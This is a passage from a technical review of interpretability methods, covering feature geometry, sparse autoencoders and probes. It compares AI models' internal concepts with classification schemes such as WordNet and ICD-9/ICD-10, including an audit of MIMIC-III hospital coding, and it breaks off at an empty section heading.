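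*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, shows how easily right angles arise. When run on emotions, the same code makes joy roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The same pattern appears in five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and in word vectors from an untrained model. Part of the cause is whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring any angles. This step rescales the word vectors so that they spread equally in every direction, which pushes them towards right angles. The rest comes from the high number of dimensions, since random vectors in *n* dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√*n*, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

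The critique makes orthogonality poor evidence on its own, although the control with separate 70 percent samples addresses part of it. The result for held-out words is stronger evidence. A vector fitted to some mammal words also picked out other mammal words, but not when the vectors were shuffled. Gemma's vocabulary therefore contains information about WordNet's classes, but that information could have a fairly simple origin.

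### What word counts can explain

Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that this co-occurrence, corrected for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words. They showed mathematically that this pattern is enough to produce a hierarchy.

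Four words are enough to see why. Put "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Let *a* be a word's co-occurrence score with itself, *s* its score with its sibling, and *c* its score with either word in the other pair:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | *a* | *s* | *c* | *c* |
| tree | *s* | *a* | *c* | *c* |
| bird | *c* | *c* | *a* | *s* |
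| fish | *c* | *c* | *s* | *a* |

Word vectors built from such a table vary most along its leading eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table only stretches when it multiplies them. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates plants from animals and has a stretch factor of *a* + *s* − 2*c*. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0) separates flowers from trees and has a factor of *a* − *s*. The first factor exceeds the second by 2(*s* − *c*), so the broad split dominates whenever siblings co-occur more often than distant relatives do. Nava and Wyart prove the equivalent for binary trees of any depth. The broadest division comes first and finer ones follow, even if nothing represents the relation "is a kind of".

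Nava and Wyart checked the prediction in word2vec, an older and much simpler method that builds word vectors from how often words occur together. Across many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, the leading directions matched the theory much better than they did with shuffled labels. The same was true of Gemma 2B's stored word vectors. Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on vectors generated from the fitted exponential curve alone, without a language model. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was again nearly at right angles to the parent's vector.

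This considerably weakens agreement with WordNet as evidence of understanding, because a table of word counts produces the same broad-to-fine arrangement without any understanding of what a fish is. But the result doesn't show that Gemma lacks understanding. People write "owl" near "bird" because they know that owls are birds, so a model can learn a real hierarchy from which words people write together. An auditor who wants to claim that the model has learned more than these word patterns should compare it with word2vec and count only the agreement beyond word2vec's.

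The theory applies directly only to word2vec. Gemma shows a similar pattern, but nobody has yet derived it from how such models train. Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context. They also looked only at Gemma's stored word vectors, not at the layers that process text.

### From child to parent inside the model

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied those layers using hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They included names longer than a single vocabulary entry, such as "Babe Ruth".

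Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, starts with the model's internal state at a child's name, such as "Tokyo", and its state at the parent's name, "Japan", some layers later. They approximate the complicated computation in between with a linear formula, *Ws* + *b*, where *s* is the child's state. They estimate *W* and *b* from eight examples for each domain and level of the hierarchy. Running the formula backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that marks things located in Japan. To find a city's country, they pick the country whose direction has the highest product with the city's state.

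They fitted the formulas on some branches and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. For each model, they kept only the items it could already place correctly in a multiple-choice quiz. The scores therefore measure how well the method finds knowledge a model has, not how much the model knows.

To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, the researchers gave it "Paris", subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. They counted a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. A stricter measure is how often the new parent, here Germany, ranks first among all the options.

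| Model | Correct parent recovered | New parent beats old one after edit | New parent ranks first after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 57% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 56% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 47% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 35% | 32.7% |

These figures are far above chance. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels, recovery fell below 2 percent, and edits in random directions almost never worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, a standard linear classifier recovered 55 percent of parents and steered 35 percent of cases. The edits also had side effects in the same model, spoiling 21 percent of previously correct answers about items unrelated to the old or new parent.

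A method can recover a concept's parent more reliably than it can steer the model with it. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method found the right parent 76 percent of the time, but its edits worked only 12 percent of the time. An auditor who saw only the recovery rate might assume that the model relies on these directions when it classifies animals. Research topics, the domain most like a library scheme, had the lowest recovery in all four models, at 51 to 66 percent.

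A harder test is whether changing one parent also changes the ancestors above it. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also move it from Eastern Asia to Western Europe and from Asia to Europe. If the edit moves Tokyo to China, the region and continent should stay the same. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and asked about each level separately. Averaged over domains and levels, the required changes succeeded in 30 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 30 percent for the linear classifier.

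On places in Llama 3.1 8B, answers that should have stayed the same did so 85 percent of the time, but a weak edit would also leave answers unchanged. Moving a place to another continent changed the country in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent. If the model were inferring the region and continent from the new country, the country would probably change most often. It seems more likely that the direction for France also contains information about Europe in general. Across all five domains, when an edit failed to produce the intended change, the model's top answer stayed the same in 86 percent of cases.

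These results are better evidence than the geometry of word vectors because the edits change the models' answers. They don't show that the models use a tree as a whole, and Sakata and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### ImageNet classes in a vision model

All these methods start with classes that the researchers supply. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) instead let an SAE find the features first, then looked for matching WordNet classes. They studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. They trained 40 SAEs, one for each layer and each with 12,288 features, on the list of numbers the model uses to summarize a whole image.

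For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it was active and found the smallest WordNet class that contained them all. Coverage is the share of that class's ImageNet members on which the feature was active:

coverage = classes on which the feature is active / all ImageNet classes under the shared parent

One feature at layer 24 was active on seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 kinds of bird. Most other features at that layer were active either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. Ninety features at layer 36 were active on more than one class and had full coverage, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays together. Sharks and whales therefore had separate features, whereas the CIFAR-100 classifier tended to confuse them.

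In this summary, the earliest layers held almost no information about the image. Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but their results show the opposite.

The 90 features are less than 1 percent of the dictionary, though some of the rest may never be active. Small groups are also easier to match. A feature for whales only has to respond to grey whales and orcas, which look alike and are both shown at sea. Olson and colleagues do not give scores for an untrained SAE or a shuffled hierarchy, so it is hard to say how many of the 90 to expect by chance.

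Coverage can also be too harsh. Suppose a feature is active on all 59 kinds of bird and one airliner. If the smallest class that contains both birds and airliners includes nearly all of ImageNet, coverage drops from 1 to about 0.06. Olson and colleagues recognize this problem and the reverse one, that a feature active on a single class always has a coverage of 1.

### One class, five features

WordNet often divides a subject differently from how people talk about it. Its classes under "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate". For their illustrations, Park and colleagues replaced these with mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, using word lists from ChatGPT that they checked by hand. Nava and Wyart removed intermediate classes whose names didn't suit their test. A comparison that uses the scheme unchanged must account for differences in level of detail, and SAEs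 introduce several more.

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. The model itself may still represent punctuation as a single concept.

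Suppose a scheme has a single class for birds, and an auditor tests an SAE on 1,000 photographs, 200 of them of birds. The SAE has five bird features, for songbirds, ducks, parrots, birds of prey and wading birds. Each is active on a different 40 of the bird photographs and on nothing else, so together they match the class perfectly. The auditor scores them with F1, which combines precision and recall.

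| Matched to the class "bird" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five bird features | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A feature active on every photograph | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A feature for outdoor scenes, active on 400 photographs, including 160 of birds | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Three of the bird features together | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All five bird features together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

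If the auditor allows one feature per class, a flawless parrot feature scores the same as a feature that is always active, and both score below a feature for outdoor scenes. This limit would lead the auditor to conclude, wrongly, that the model has no good concept of a bird and that all five bird features are concepts missing from the scheme. Allowing three features helps, but the right number depends on how finely the SAE divides birds, which the auditor doesn't know in advance.

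Removing the limit creates the opposite problem, because enough narrow features can cover any set of photographs. A sensible check is to build the best combination of features for 200 random photographs and test it on new ones.

Even if the combination scores perfectly, the model may not have a general concept of birds. It might represent ducks and parrots separately. One test, based on Park and colleagues' geometry, is whether the directions of the five features share a component, as those of mammal and bird did in the three-dimensional example. They should if the features have a common parent. A linear probe on the model's own activations is a more direct test, since it doesn't depend on how the SAE has divided them.

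### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. The SAE has a general bird feature, but it does not activate on ducks because a duck feature activates instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, attributes this to the training objective. Suppose *w*₁ and *w*₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "bird" and "duck", so that a photograph of a duck has activations *w*₁ + *w*₂. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at a value of 1 to reconstruct these activations, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2. If the duck feature points along *w*₁ + *w*₂ instead, it can reconstruct them alone. Scaled to length 1, it needs a value of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Because the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, training favors the version in which the bird feature does not activate on ducks.

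In the bird example, a general feature that covers every bird except the 40 ducks has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, so an auditor would probably accept it as a match. The model's activations contain the bird direction for ducks too, and a probe could find it there. But anyone who looked at the feature's misses would see that they were all ducks, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent ducks as birds.

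Researchers usually measure absorption with the first letters of words, because the right answer is never in dispute. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), they fit a linear classifier to the model's activations to find the direction for, say, words that begin with S. They then select the SAE features that best detect the letter and count the cases those features miss. They use the same task to detect splitting, which they record when an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary may therefore find more of a scheme's narrow classes while its broad features miss more cases.

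### Different features from the same model

Changing only an SAE's random starting values can also change which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different starting values. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and the runs shared only 30 percent of them. The pattern held for three language models and several kinds of SAE. SAEs that keep only the *K* largest entries were less stable across runs than those that penalize large entries.

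Researchers often count shared features by pairing each feature in one SAE with a single feature in the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. This has the same problem as matching features to classes one by one. If one SAE has a bird feature and the other has five narrower ones, at most one of the five can pair with it. A low figure therefore doesn't mean that the unmatched 70 percent of features are noise.

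*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model of how a broad feature in one SAE splits into narrower features in another. The narrow features divide the broad feature's cases among themselves, and their contributions add up to exactly what the broad feature contributed. The two SAEs would then describe the same thing at different levels of detail, even though pairing their features one to one would leave most of them unmatched.

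In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. As a group, though, they reflected directions that recurred across runs, which each SAE had split into features differently.

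A class that matches a feature in one SAE may have no match in another SAE trained on the same model. An auditor can train several SAEs and report how many have a feature that matches each class. If the results differ, it makes sense to check whether groups of features span the same directions before concluding that the model lacks the class.

### SAEs with more than one level

Matryoshka SAEs, a newer type, arrange their features in nested groups, and training encourages some groups to learn broad concepts and others narrow ones. A small group has to reconstruct the activations by itself before larger groups add detail. This should discourage absorption, because if a bird feature did not activate on ducks, the small group would reconstruct the activations for ducks poorly.

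Matryoshka SAEs still produce a flat list, with no links between a broad feature and the narrow ones that belong to it. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links in. Their team includes Park, and the design follows the earlier geometry, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Each broad feature has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when the broad feature is active and contributes at most one narrow feature:

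reconstruction = sum over active broad features of (broad feature + one narrow feature beneath it)

Training also penalizes errors in the reconstruction from the broad features alone, so that they have to mean something by themselves.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia text in many languages. The hierarchical version reconstructed activations as well as an ordinary SAE that used four times as much compute. It also showed less absorption, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

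In a further test, Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active features for an English sentence with those for its French translation. The number of features found in only one of the two sets can range from 0 to 16. It averaged 8.4 for the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 for the ordinary one, so the hierarchical SAE had fewer separate features for the same thing in different languages. The researchers call the improvement in interpretability moderate. They compared their design only with an ordinary SAE, so it is unclear from these figures whether it does better than a Matryoshka SAE.

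Some of the learned families resemble parts of a classification scheme. A broad feature for marriage has narrower features for divorce and engagement, and a broad feature for US states has a narrower one for the Midwest. Other families would look odd in any expert's hierarchy. For a passage about the creator of the Smurfs, whose pen name was Peyo, the SAE used a broad feature for words that sound like "pay" and a narrow one for "Pey". WordNet has no class for words that sound alike, but a language model has to handle spelling as well as meaning.

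The design of these SAEs also fixes the shape of the hierarchy. It has only two levels, while the occupations in WordNet cover nine, and every broad feature gets the same number of narrow ones, either 16 or 64, much like the fixed group size in CIFAR-100. But the SAEs learn their levels from activations alone, unlike features trained to match a given ontology, so a match with WordNet would be informative. Muchane and colleagues judged the hierarchy by reading examples and didn't score it against WordNet.

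## ICD-9: checking hospital records against the disease classification

A US hospital's disease codes affect what insurers pay. After each stay, professional coders read the patient's notes and assign ICD codes to the illnesses and treatments they find. Boggust and colleagues applied abstraction alignment to codes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. People had assigned all of these codes, so this part of the work examined a dataset rather than an AI model. The researchers wanted to find problems in the records before anyone trained a model on them.

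### How the audit worked

The reference ontology was the ICD-9 hierarchy, which has 21,116 classes on seven levels. Acute frontal sinusitis, for example, comes under acute respiratory infections. The top level consists of diseases and injuries, procedures, V codes for other circumstances that affect health, and E codes for external causes of injury.

For each of 3,372 records, Boggust and colleagues gave each code a value of 1 if a coder had assigned it and 0 otherwise. They then summed these values up the tree, so a class's total is the number of codes assigned at or below it.

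These totals can't be read like a model's probabilities, because several codes can be correct for the same record. A record with codes for diabetes and hypertension describes a patient who has both, whereas an image classifier that divides its probability between shark and whale is unsure which animal is in the picture. Concept co-confusion, the score for pairs of classes, therefore shows only how often two codes appear on the same record. Its published formula gives 0 when both codes have the value 1, so the researchers presumably rescaled the values first. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a frequent pair is a problem.

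Boggust and colleagues asked four experts to do this. Two were medical coders with decades of experience at major hospitals, and two managed the use of the ICD at national health organizations. The managers chose to be interviewed together, so the audit is based on three video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each. In each interview, the experts explored the data with an interactive tool while thinking aloud.

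### What the experts found

One coder thought the mix of codes looked right, since a single visit might produce twenty diagnosis codes, two procedure codes and perhaps a V or E code. The other coder noticed many cardiovascular and endocrine diseases and very little on pregnancy and childbirth. That seemed natural for a large hospital, but the two ICD managers worried that a model trained on these records would do badly in a place like a stand-alone maternity clinic.

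The type of ward probably explains more than the size of the hospital. Johnson and colleagues (2016) report in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* that the median age of the adult patients was 65.8 and that over a third of them went first to one of two cardiac units. The managers were right that such a model would need testing elsewhere. But this doesn't conflict with the ICD, which doesn't specify how common each disease should be.

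The experts also complained about residual classes. They saw "other" and "unspecified" diagnoses together on many records, and one of the coders objected: "Our job is to code to the highest level of specificity". They explained that a good coder often goes back to the doctor for the missing detail, partly because insurers are more likely to pay a precise claim. They feared that a model trained on the records would overuse unspecified codes, or would never learn to distinguish the diseases grouped under those codes.

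The published example doesn't establish the complaint, though it may well be justified. The example pairs "other metabolic and immunity diseases" (270–279) with "other and unspecified anemias" (285), which are both headings. The first is called "other" only because thyroid disease, diabetes and nutritional deficiencies have their own headings, and it includes gout, obesity and high cholesterol. The second includes anemia from sudden blood loss. Because the method adds up codes along the tree, a patient with gout and anemia from sudden blood loss would count as having two "other" diagnoses, even though the coder chose a specific code for each. To measure the problem, an auditor would have to count residual codes at the lowest level and reread a sample of the notes to see whether a better code was available.

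Boggust and colleagues call their interviews exploratory and acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with any other. A plain count of codes per chapter would have revealed the shortage of pregnancies just as well. Still, the audit shows that experts who know little about machine learning can raise useful objections to a dataset when someone arranges it by a scheme they know.

### Which edition the hospital used

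Boggust and colleagues present the findings partly as departures from WHO's standards, but the hospital used the US edition of ICD-9, not WHO's. MIMIC's *diagnoses icd*, the documentation for the table of diagnoses, describes the codes as ICD-9-CM, the US "clinical modification" of the ninth revision. The hierarchy in the audit also has a branch for procedures, which CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Ninth Revision, Clinical Modification (ICD-9-CM)* lists as part of the US edition. The United States used WHO's own ICD-9 for death certificates until 1999.

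The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) oversaw ICD-9-CM together with another federal agency, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Their *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2011) states that the HIPAA law required coders to follow its guidelines, so the hospital's coders answered to US rules. The audit didn't compare the records with WHO's edition and instructions, so it can't show a departure from WHO's standards. The experts compared the records with their own expectations of good coding, which for the two coders among them included getting claims paid.

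The US rules also conflict with how the audit treats parent classes. Boggust and colleagues allow a record to carry both sickle-cell anemia (282.6) and its parent, hereditary hemolytic anemias (282). Under CMS and NCHS's *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines For Coding and Reporting* (2003), a code is invalid unless it has all the digits available for it, so a coder may not assign 282. A bare parent code in the data is therefore a coding or typing error. Auditors who accept it as normal will overlook the vagueness that the experts complained about.

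The agencies use a heart attack, code 410, as their example. The fourth digit gives the part of the heart affected, and the fifth identifies the episode of care. Two codes at the bottom of the tree can therefore describe the same disease in the same part of the heart and differ only in the episode of care. A model could understand heart attacks very well without grouping them that way. The hospital generated the codes for billing, and their order on the record affects reimbursement, according to MIMIC.

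### Why residual classes make a poor standard

CMS and NCHS reserve "other" codes for details that have no specific code, and "unspecified" codes for notes too vague to support a more specific one. A large "other" class therefore suggests that the scheme lacks some codes it needs, while a large "unspecified" class suggests that the notes lack detail.

Residual classes can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose 300 patients have anemia. Coders assign 100 of them to iron deficiency, 100 to sudden blood loss and 100 to "unspecified", because the notes for the last group don't mention a cause. In fact, half of that group has iron deficiency and half has lost blood. A model that works out the cause from laboratory results is right about all 300 patients but agrees with the codes on only 200. Another model that has merely learned to recognize vague notes could agree on all 300. The second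 model is better for billing, but its higher score is misleading as a test of whether a model's concepts of anemia match the medical ones.

The contents of an "other" class also depend on which other classes the scheme has. The US edition in force since October 2026 splits up "other cardiomyopathies" and "other specified cardiac arrhythmias", according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. A model that matched either class perfectly in September would match it less well in October, even if neither the model nor the patients had changed.

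An auditor can reduce this problem by scoring residual classes separately and reporting how many records fall into them. In ICD-9-CM, a fourth digit of 8 or a fifth digit of 9 usually means "other", and a fourth digit of 9 or a fifth digit of 0 usually means "unspecified". These rules have exceptions, so the auditor should also check the code titles.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

Boggust and colleagues point out that the overuse of residual codes corresponds to a change WHO made in ICD-10 to increase specificity. They take this as a sign that their method can reveal weaknesses in a scheme as well as in a dataset. The dates weaken this argument, because WHO's ICD-10 took effect in 1993, before the hospital created any of these records. US hospitals kept using ICD-9-CM until October 1, 2015, according to CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Clinical Modification (ICD–CM)*. By the time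 of the interviews, ICD-10 had been in use for years and may have shaped what the experts expected from the old records.

ICD-10-CM, the US version of the tenth revision, is much more detailed than ICD-9. The ICD-9 diagnosis table in MIMIC's *d icd diagnoses* has 14,567 entries, while ICD-10-CM now has 74,879 billable codes, according to HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM*, a software vendor's summary of the official file. Some of the added detail is medical, and some is closer to a description of the case. The new codes for ectopic pregnancy, for instance, record whether it is on the right or the left.

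More specific classes leave fewer cases in "other", but they can put more in "unspecified". The ectopic pregnancy codes, for example, have a third version for notes that don't mention the side. Until September 2026, a note that said only "dilated cardiomyopathy" matched the code I42.0 exactly. In October I42.0 became a heading, so the same note now gets I42.00, "unspecified". CMS's *Coding Conventions* confirms that ICD-10-CM still has both kinds of residual class.

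The change of revision also complicates any audit that covers a long period. MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, contains codes from both revisions, and MIMIC's *The d_icd_diagnoses table* mentions conversion tables between them. Converting an old code can't restore a detail that the coder never recorded. An auditor who converts everything to ICD-10 would find many vague old records and might mistake the difference between old and new records for a change in medical practice.

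### Medical features inside a coding model

Researchers have long used MIMIC-III to train models that assign ICD-9 codes automatically. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) examined the internals of one of these models, PLM-ICD, which builds on a medical language model with 110 million parameters, small by current standards. Their study is an early attempt to find medical features in a medical coding model without naming them in advance.

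The usual way to explain such a model's choices was label attention, which scores how much each word matters for each code. Sometimes the highlighted words made no sense, such as "and" for a postoperative wound infection. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model's embedding of "and" also held information from the surrounding text. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings, an approach they call dictionary learning, and found that "and" activated a feature for wounds that fail to heal.

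They then tested the features by ablation, which means removing a feature and seeing what changes. If *x* is a word's embedding, *f* the strength of the feature and *h* its direction, the edited embedding is

*x̃* = *x* − *f* · *h*

Removing a feature for depression should lower the predicted probability of depressive disorders without changing that of wound infections. Wu and colleagues measured this by dividing the fall in the most likely code's probability by the total change in all the others, so a higher ratio means a more selective effect. They also checked whether the features active on filler words highlighted by label attention, such as "and", pointed to the right code. Finally, a physician and a medical trainee tried to pick the odd one out from sets of five words, four of which strongly activated the same feature.

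| Method | Selectivity of removal | Right code found for filler words | Odd word found by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE that penalizes large entries | 0.326 | 91% | 49% |
| SPINE, another type of SAE | 0.319 | 89% | 56% |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 0.318 | 53% | 41% |
| The embedding's own entries | 0.273 | 61% | 45% |
| Random directions | 0.002 | 37% | 44% |
| Removing the whole word | 0.316 | – | – |

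Wu and colleagues emphasize that their method had the most selective effect, but its lead over removing the whole word is only 0.01. The result for filler words is much stronger. The test was lenient because the right code only had to be among the top ten for any one active feature. Random directions passed 37 percent of the time. Even so, the SAEs did far better than any alternative.

The raters' results are weak evidence. Guessing would give 20 percent, but the raters scored 44 percent on random directions, so they could often spot the odd word without a meaningful feature. With about 100 sets for each method, even the gap between 56 and 45 percent is only about one and a half standard errors.

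Wu and colleagues also tried steering the model by giving it a blank input, turning up one feature at a time and counting the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. SPINE's features could do this to 3,681 codes, but so could random directions. Only 1,353 SPINE features had such an effect, far fewer than the number of codes they moved, so Wu and colleagues infer that the features probably stand for broader concepts than individual codes. If so, some of them might match the headings higher up in the ICD, but the study compared features only with individual codes. Some connection between features and codes was to be expected, because the model had learned to predict those codes.

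### How well language models assign codes

Newer work mostly asks general language models to write the codes themselves. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports results for Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, on synthetic clinical notes.

| Task | F1 |
|---|---|
| Exact ICD-10-CM code, before fine-tuning | 0.180 |
| Exact ICD-10-CM code, after fine-tuning | 0.704 |
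| Exact code plus the supporting passage in the note, after fine-tuning | 0.629 |
| Broad category only, after fine-tuning | 0.864 |

The first score is weak evidence of whether the untuned model understood the diseases. The code "I42.0" doesn't describe dilated cardiomyopathy, so a model can recognize the condition in a note and still fail to recall its code. An auditor interested in concepts should therefore ask for the name of the class, or supply a list of codes with their titles, before blaming a low score on the model's medical knowledge. After fine-tuning, the gap between the last row and the exact-code score suggests that many of the remaining errors are within the right category.

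Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that language models not adapted to ICD coding often invent codes, confuse clinically similar diagnoses and miss rare codes. Only the confusion between similar diagnoses bears directly on how a model groups diseases. Ortega and colleagues also describe earlier work by Hou and colleagues, who trained a model first on the definitions of 74,260 ICD codes and then on real notes full of abbreviations and typing errors. The model did much better than an untuned GPT-3.5, which fits the idea that learning the code list is partly separate from learning to read the notes.

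Ortega and colleagues worked with short diagnoses written by mental health staff in Spain. A panel of experts had matched 79,048 of them to 85 standard diagnoses. The best system, a fine-tuned text-embedding model with 550 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.866. That score pools all decisions, so it mostly reflects performance on common codes, and 29 of the codes made up 80 percent of the labels. Rare codes remained difficult. Some of the original descriptions contained abbreviated ICD codes, which the researchers replaced with their full titles before training, so those descriptions may have included part of the answer.

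These scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, since Llama 3-70B is two years old and the Spanish system is tiny by comparison. A more lasting problem is that the benchmarks treat hospital coders' choices as the correct answers. If a coder chose an unspecified code and a model finds the specific one in the notes, the model's answer counts as an error. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) still uses MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which it calls standard benchmarks from "a limited clinical data ecosystem".

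### How far human coders agree

Human coders also disagree with one another, much more on some diagnoses than on others. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses*, two raters assigned 105 codes based on ICD-10 to diagnoses that family doctors had typed into patient records. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was at least 0.81 for 69 of the codes and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. It was 0.97 for high blood pressure.

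Uncorrected agreement was above 98 percent for every code except "no diagnosis", but raters can agree this often by chance when a code is rare. If two raters each assign a code to 1 percent of records at random, they will agree on 98 percent of the records, almost always because neither used the code. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. A model's accuracy on a rare code needs the same correction.

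The high kappas also come from a fairly easy task. The raters read short diagnoses, and several of the codes combined diagnoses, such as single and recurrent depression. Hospital coders find the diagnoses in a long set of notes and choose among far more codes.

*Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* is less reassuring about hospital coding. The researchers compared coded hospital records with a second reading of the patients' charts, using broad conditions such as dementia and kidney failure. Kappa ranged from 0 for blood-loss anemia in smaller, non-specialist hospitals to 1 for HIV in several groups. Both extremes occurred in rare conditions, where a few patients can change kappa substantially. Agreement did not vary consistently with whether coders worked full time or handled many records, so hiring more experienced coders might not remove the disagreements.

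Sometimes more than one code is correct. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes a trial of ICD-11 in China in which coders took an exam of 25 cases. Two experienced coders decided the answers, a third settled disputes, and the answer key accepted alternatives for some cases. MIMIC-III has one set of codes for each hospital stay, so a model that chooses an equally valid alternative gets no credit.

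These kappas cannot be compared directly with Llama 3-70B's F1 of 0.704, because the measures, notes and levels of detail all differ. A fair comparison would need a second coder's F1 on the same notes. It would also need to be broken down by code, because a model that disagrees with a coder about HIV has probably made a mistake, while a disagreement about anemia may be no worse than one between two human coders.

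## ICD-10: models trained on the codes they are tested against

Some medical models take as input the codes already on a patient's record, rather than a doctor's notes, and learn to predict codes that are missing or still to come. Comparing such a model with the ICD is partly circular. If K21, the code for acid reflux, is one of the inputs, the model has to represent K21, and an SAE trained on the model will probably have a feature that is active only on K21. That feature matches an ICD class perfectly, but it would match just as well if K21 covered an arbitrary set of patients.

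The circularity guarantees agreement between the model and ICD-10 about individual classes, but not about how the classes relate, unless the designers also supply the hierarchy. Otherwise, the model receives each code as an arbitrary number, with no sign that reflux (K21) and gastritis (K29) are both diseases of the digestive system. If it still represents them as similar, it has learned this from the records.

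### A model of half a million medical histories

UK Biobank is a research database of health records and genetic data from British volunteers. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 of these volunteers. Each diagnosis is one of 1,127 three-character ICD-10 codes, with the date it first appears in the person's records. During training, the researchers hid some events in each history and had the model fill them in from the events before and after. Its first guess is right for 18.3 percent of hidden diagnoses in new patients.

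The model also receives the ICD hierarchy. For each event, it adds up several vectors:

input = code + type of event + block + chapter + date

A block is a group of neighboring codes, such as K20–K31 for the oesophagus, stomach and duodenum. When the researchers hid a code, they also hid its block and chapter so the answer did not leak. But adding the vectors for code, block and chapter together puts the ICD's tree into the model before any training. If these vectors start out random and equally long, they are nearly perpendicular to one another. Leaving out the date and the type of event, two codes in the same block then share two of their three parts, so their cosine similarity is about 0.67. The similarity is about 0.33 for codes in the same chapter but different blocks, and about 0 for codes in different chapters. An untrained model would therefore agree well with the ICD's tree.

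The hierarchy inputs seem to have been unnecessary. In a trial with a larger version of the model, the error on held-out patients was 3.345 with blocks and chapters and 3.338 without them. Removing dates and ages raised it to 3.786. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned the ICD's chapters from patients' histories should use the version without the hierarchy inputs. It predicts equally well, and its agreement with the chapters would be evidence of learning because it was not given them as inputs.

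### Features that detect a single code

Antal and colleagues trained a 4,096-feature SAE for each of the model's two layers. Of the 8,192 features, 7,712 were active at least once. The SAEs reconstructed over 99.7 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

The researchers described each feature by having a program search for a simple rule that predicts when it is active, such as "the code is K21 and the patient also has K29". They scored each rule's predictions on new patients, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The median score was 0.70 for the 7,167 features that were active at least ten times.

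The rules for the largest group, 2,037 features, needed only the identity of the event, and their median score was 1.00. One detector for each of the 1,127 codes in each of the two layers would make 2,254 features, so this group looks much like a copy of the input vocabulary. An auditor who counted matches could report some 2,000 features that fit ICD-10 classes, but nearly all of that agreement would be circular. Rules that also depended on a patient's other diagnoses scored lower, with a median of 0.51, or 0.32 if the order of the diagnoses mattered.

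### What the diagnoses alone would predict

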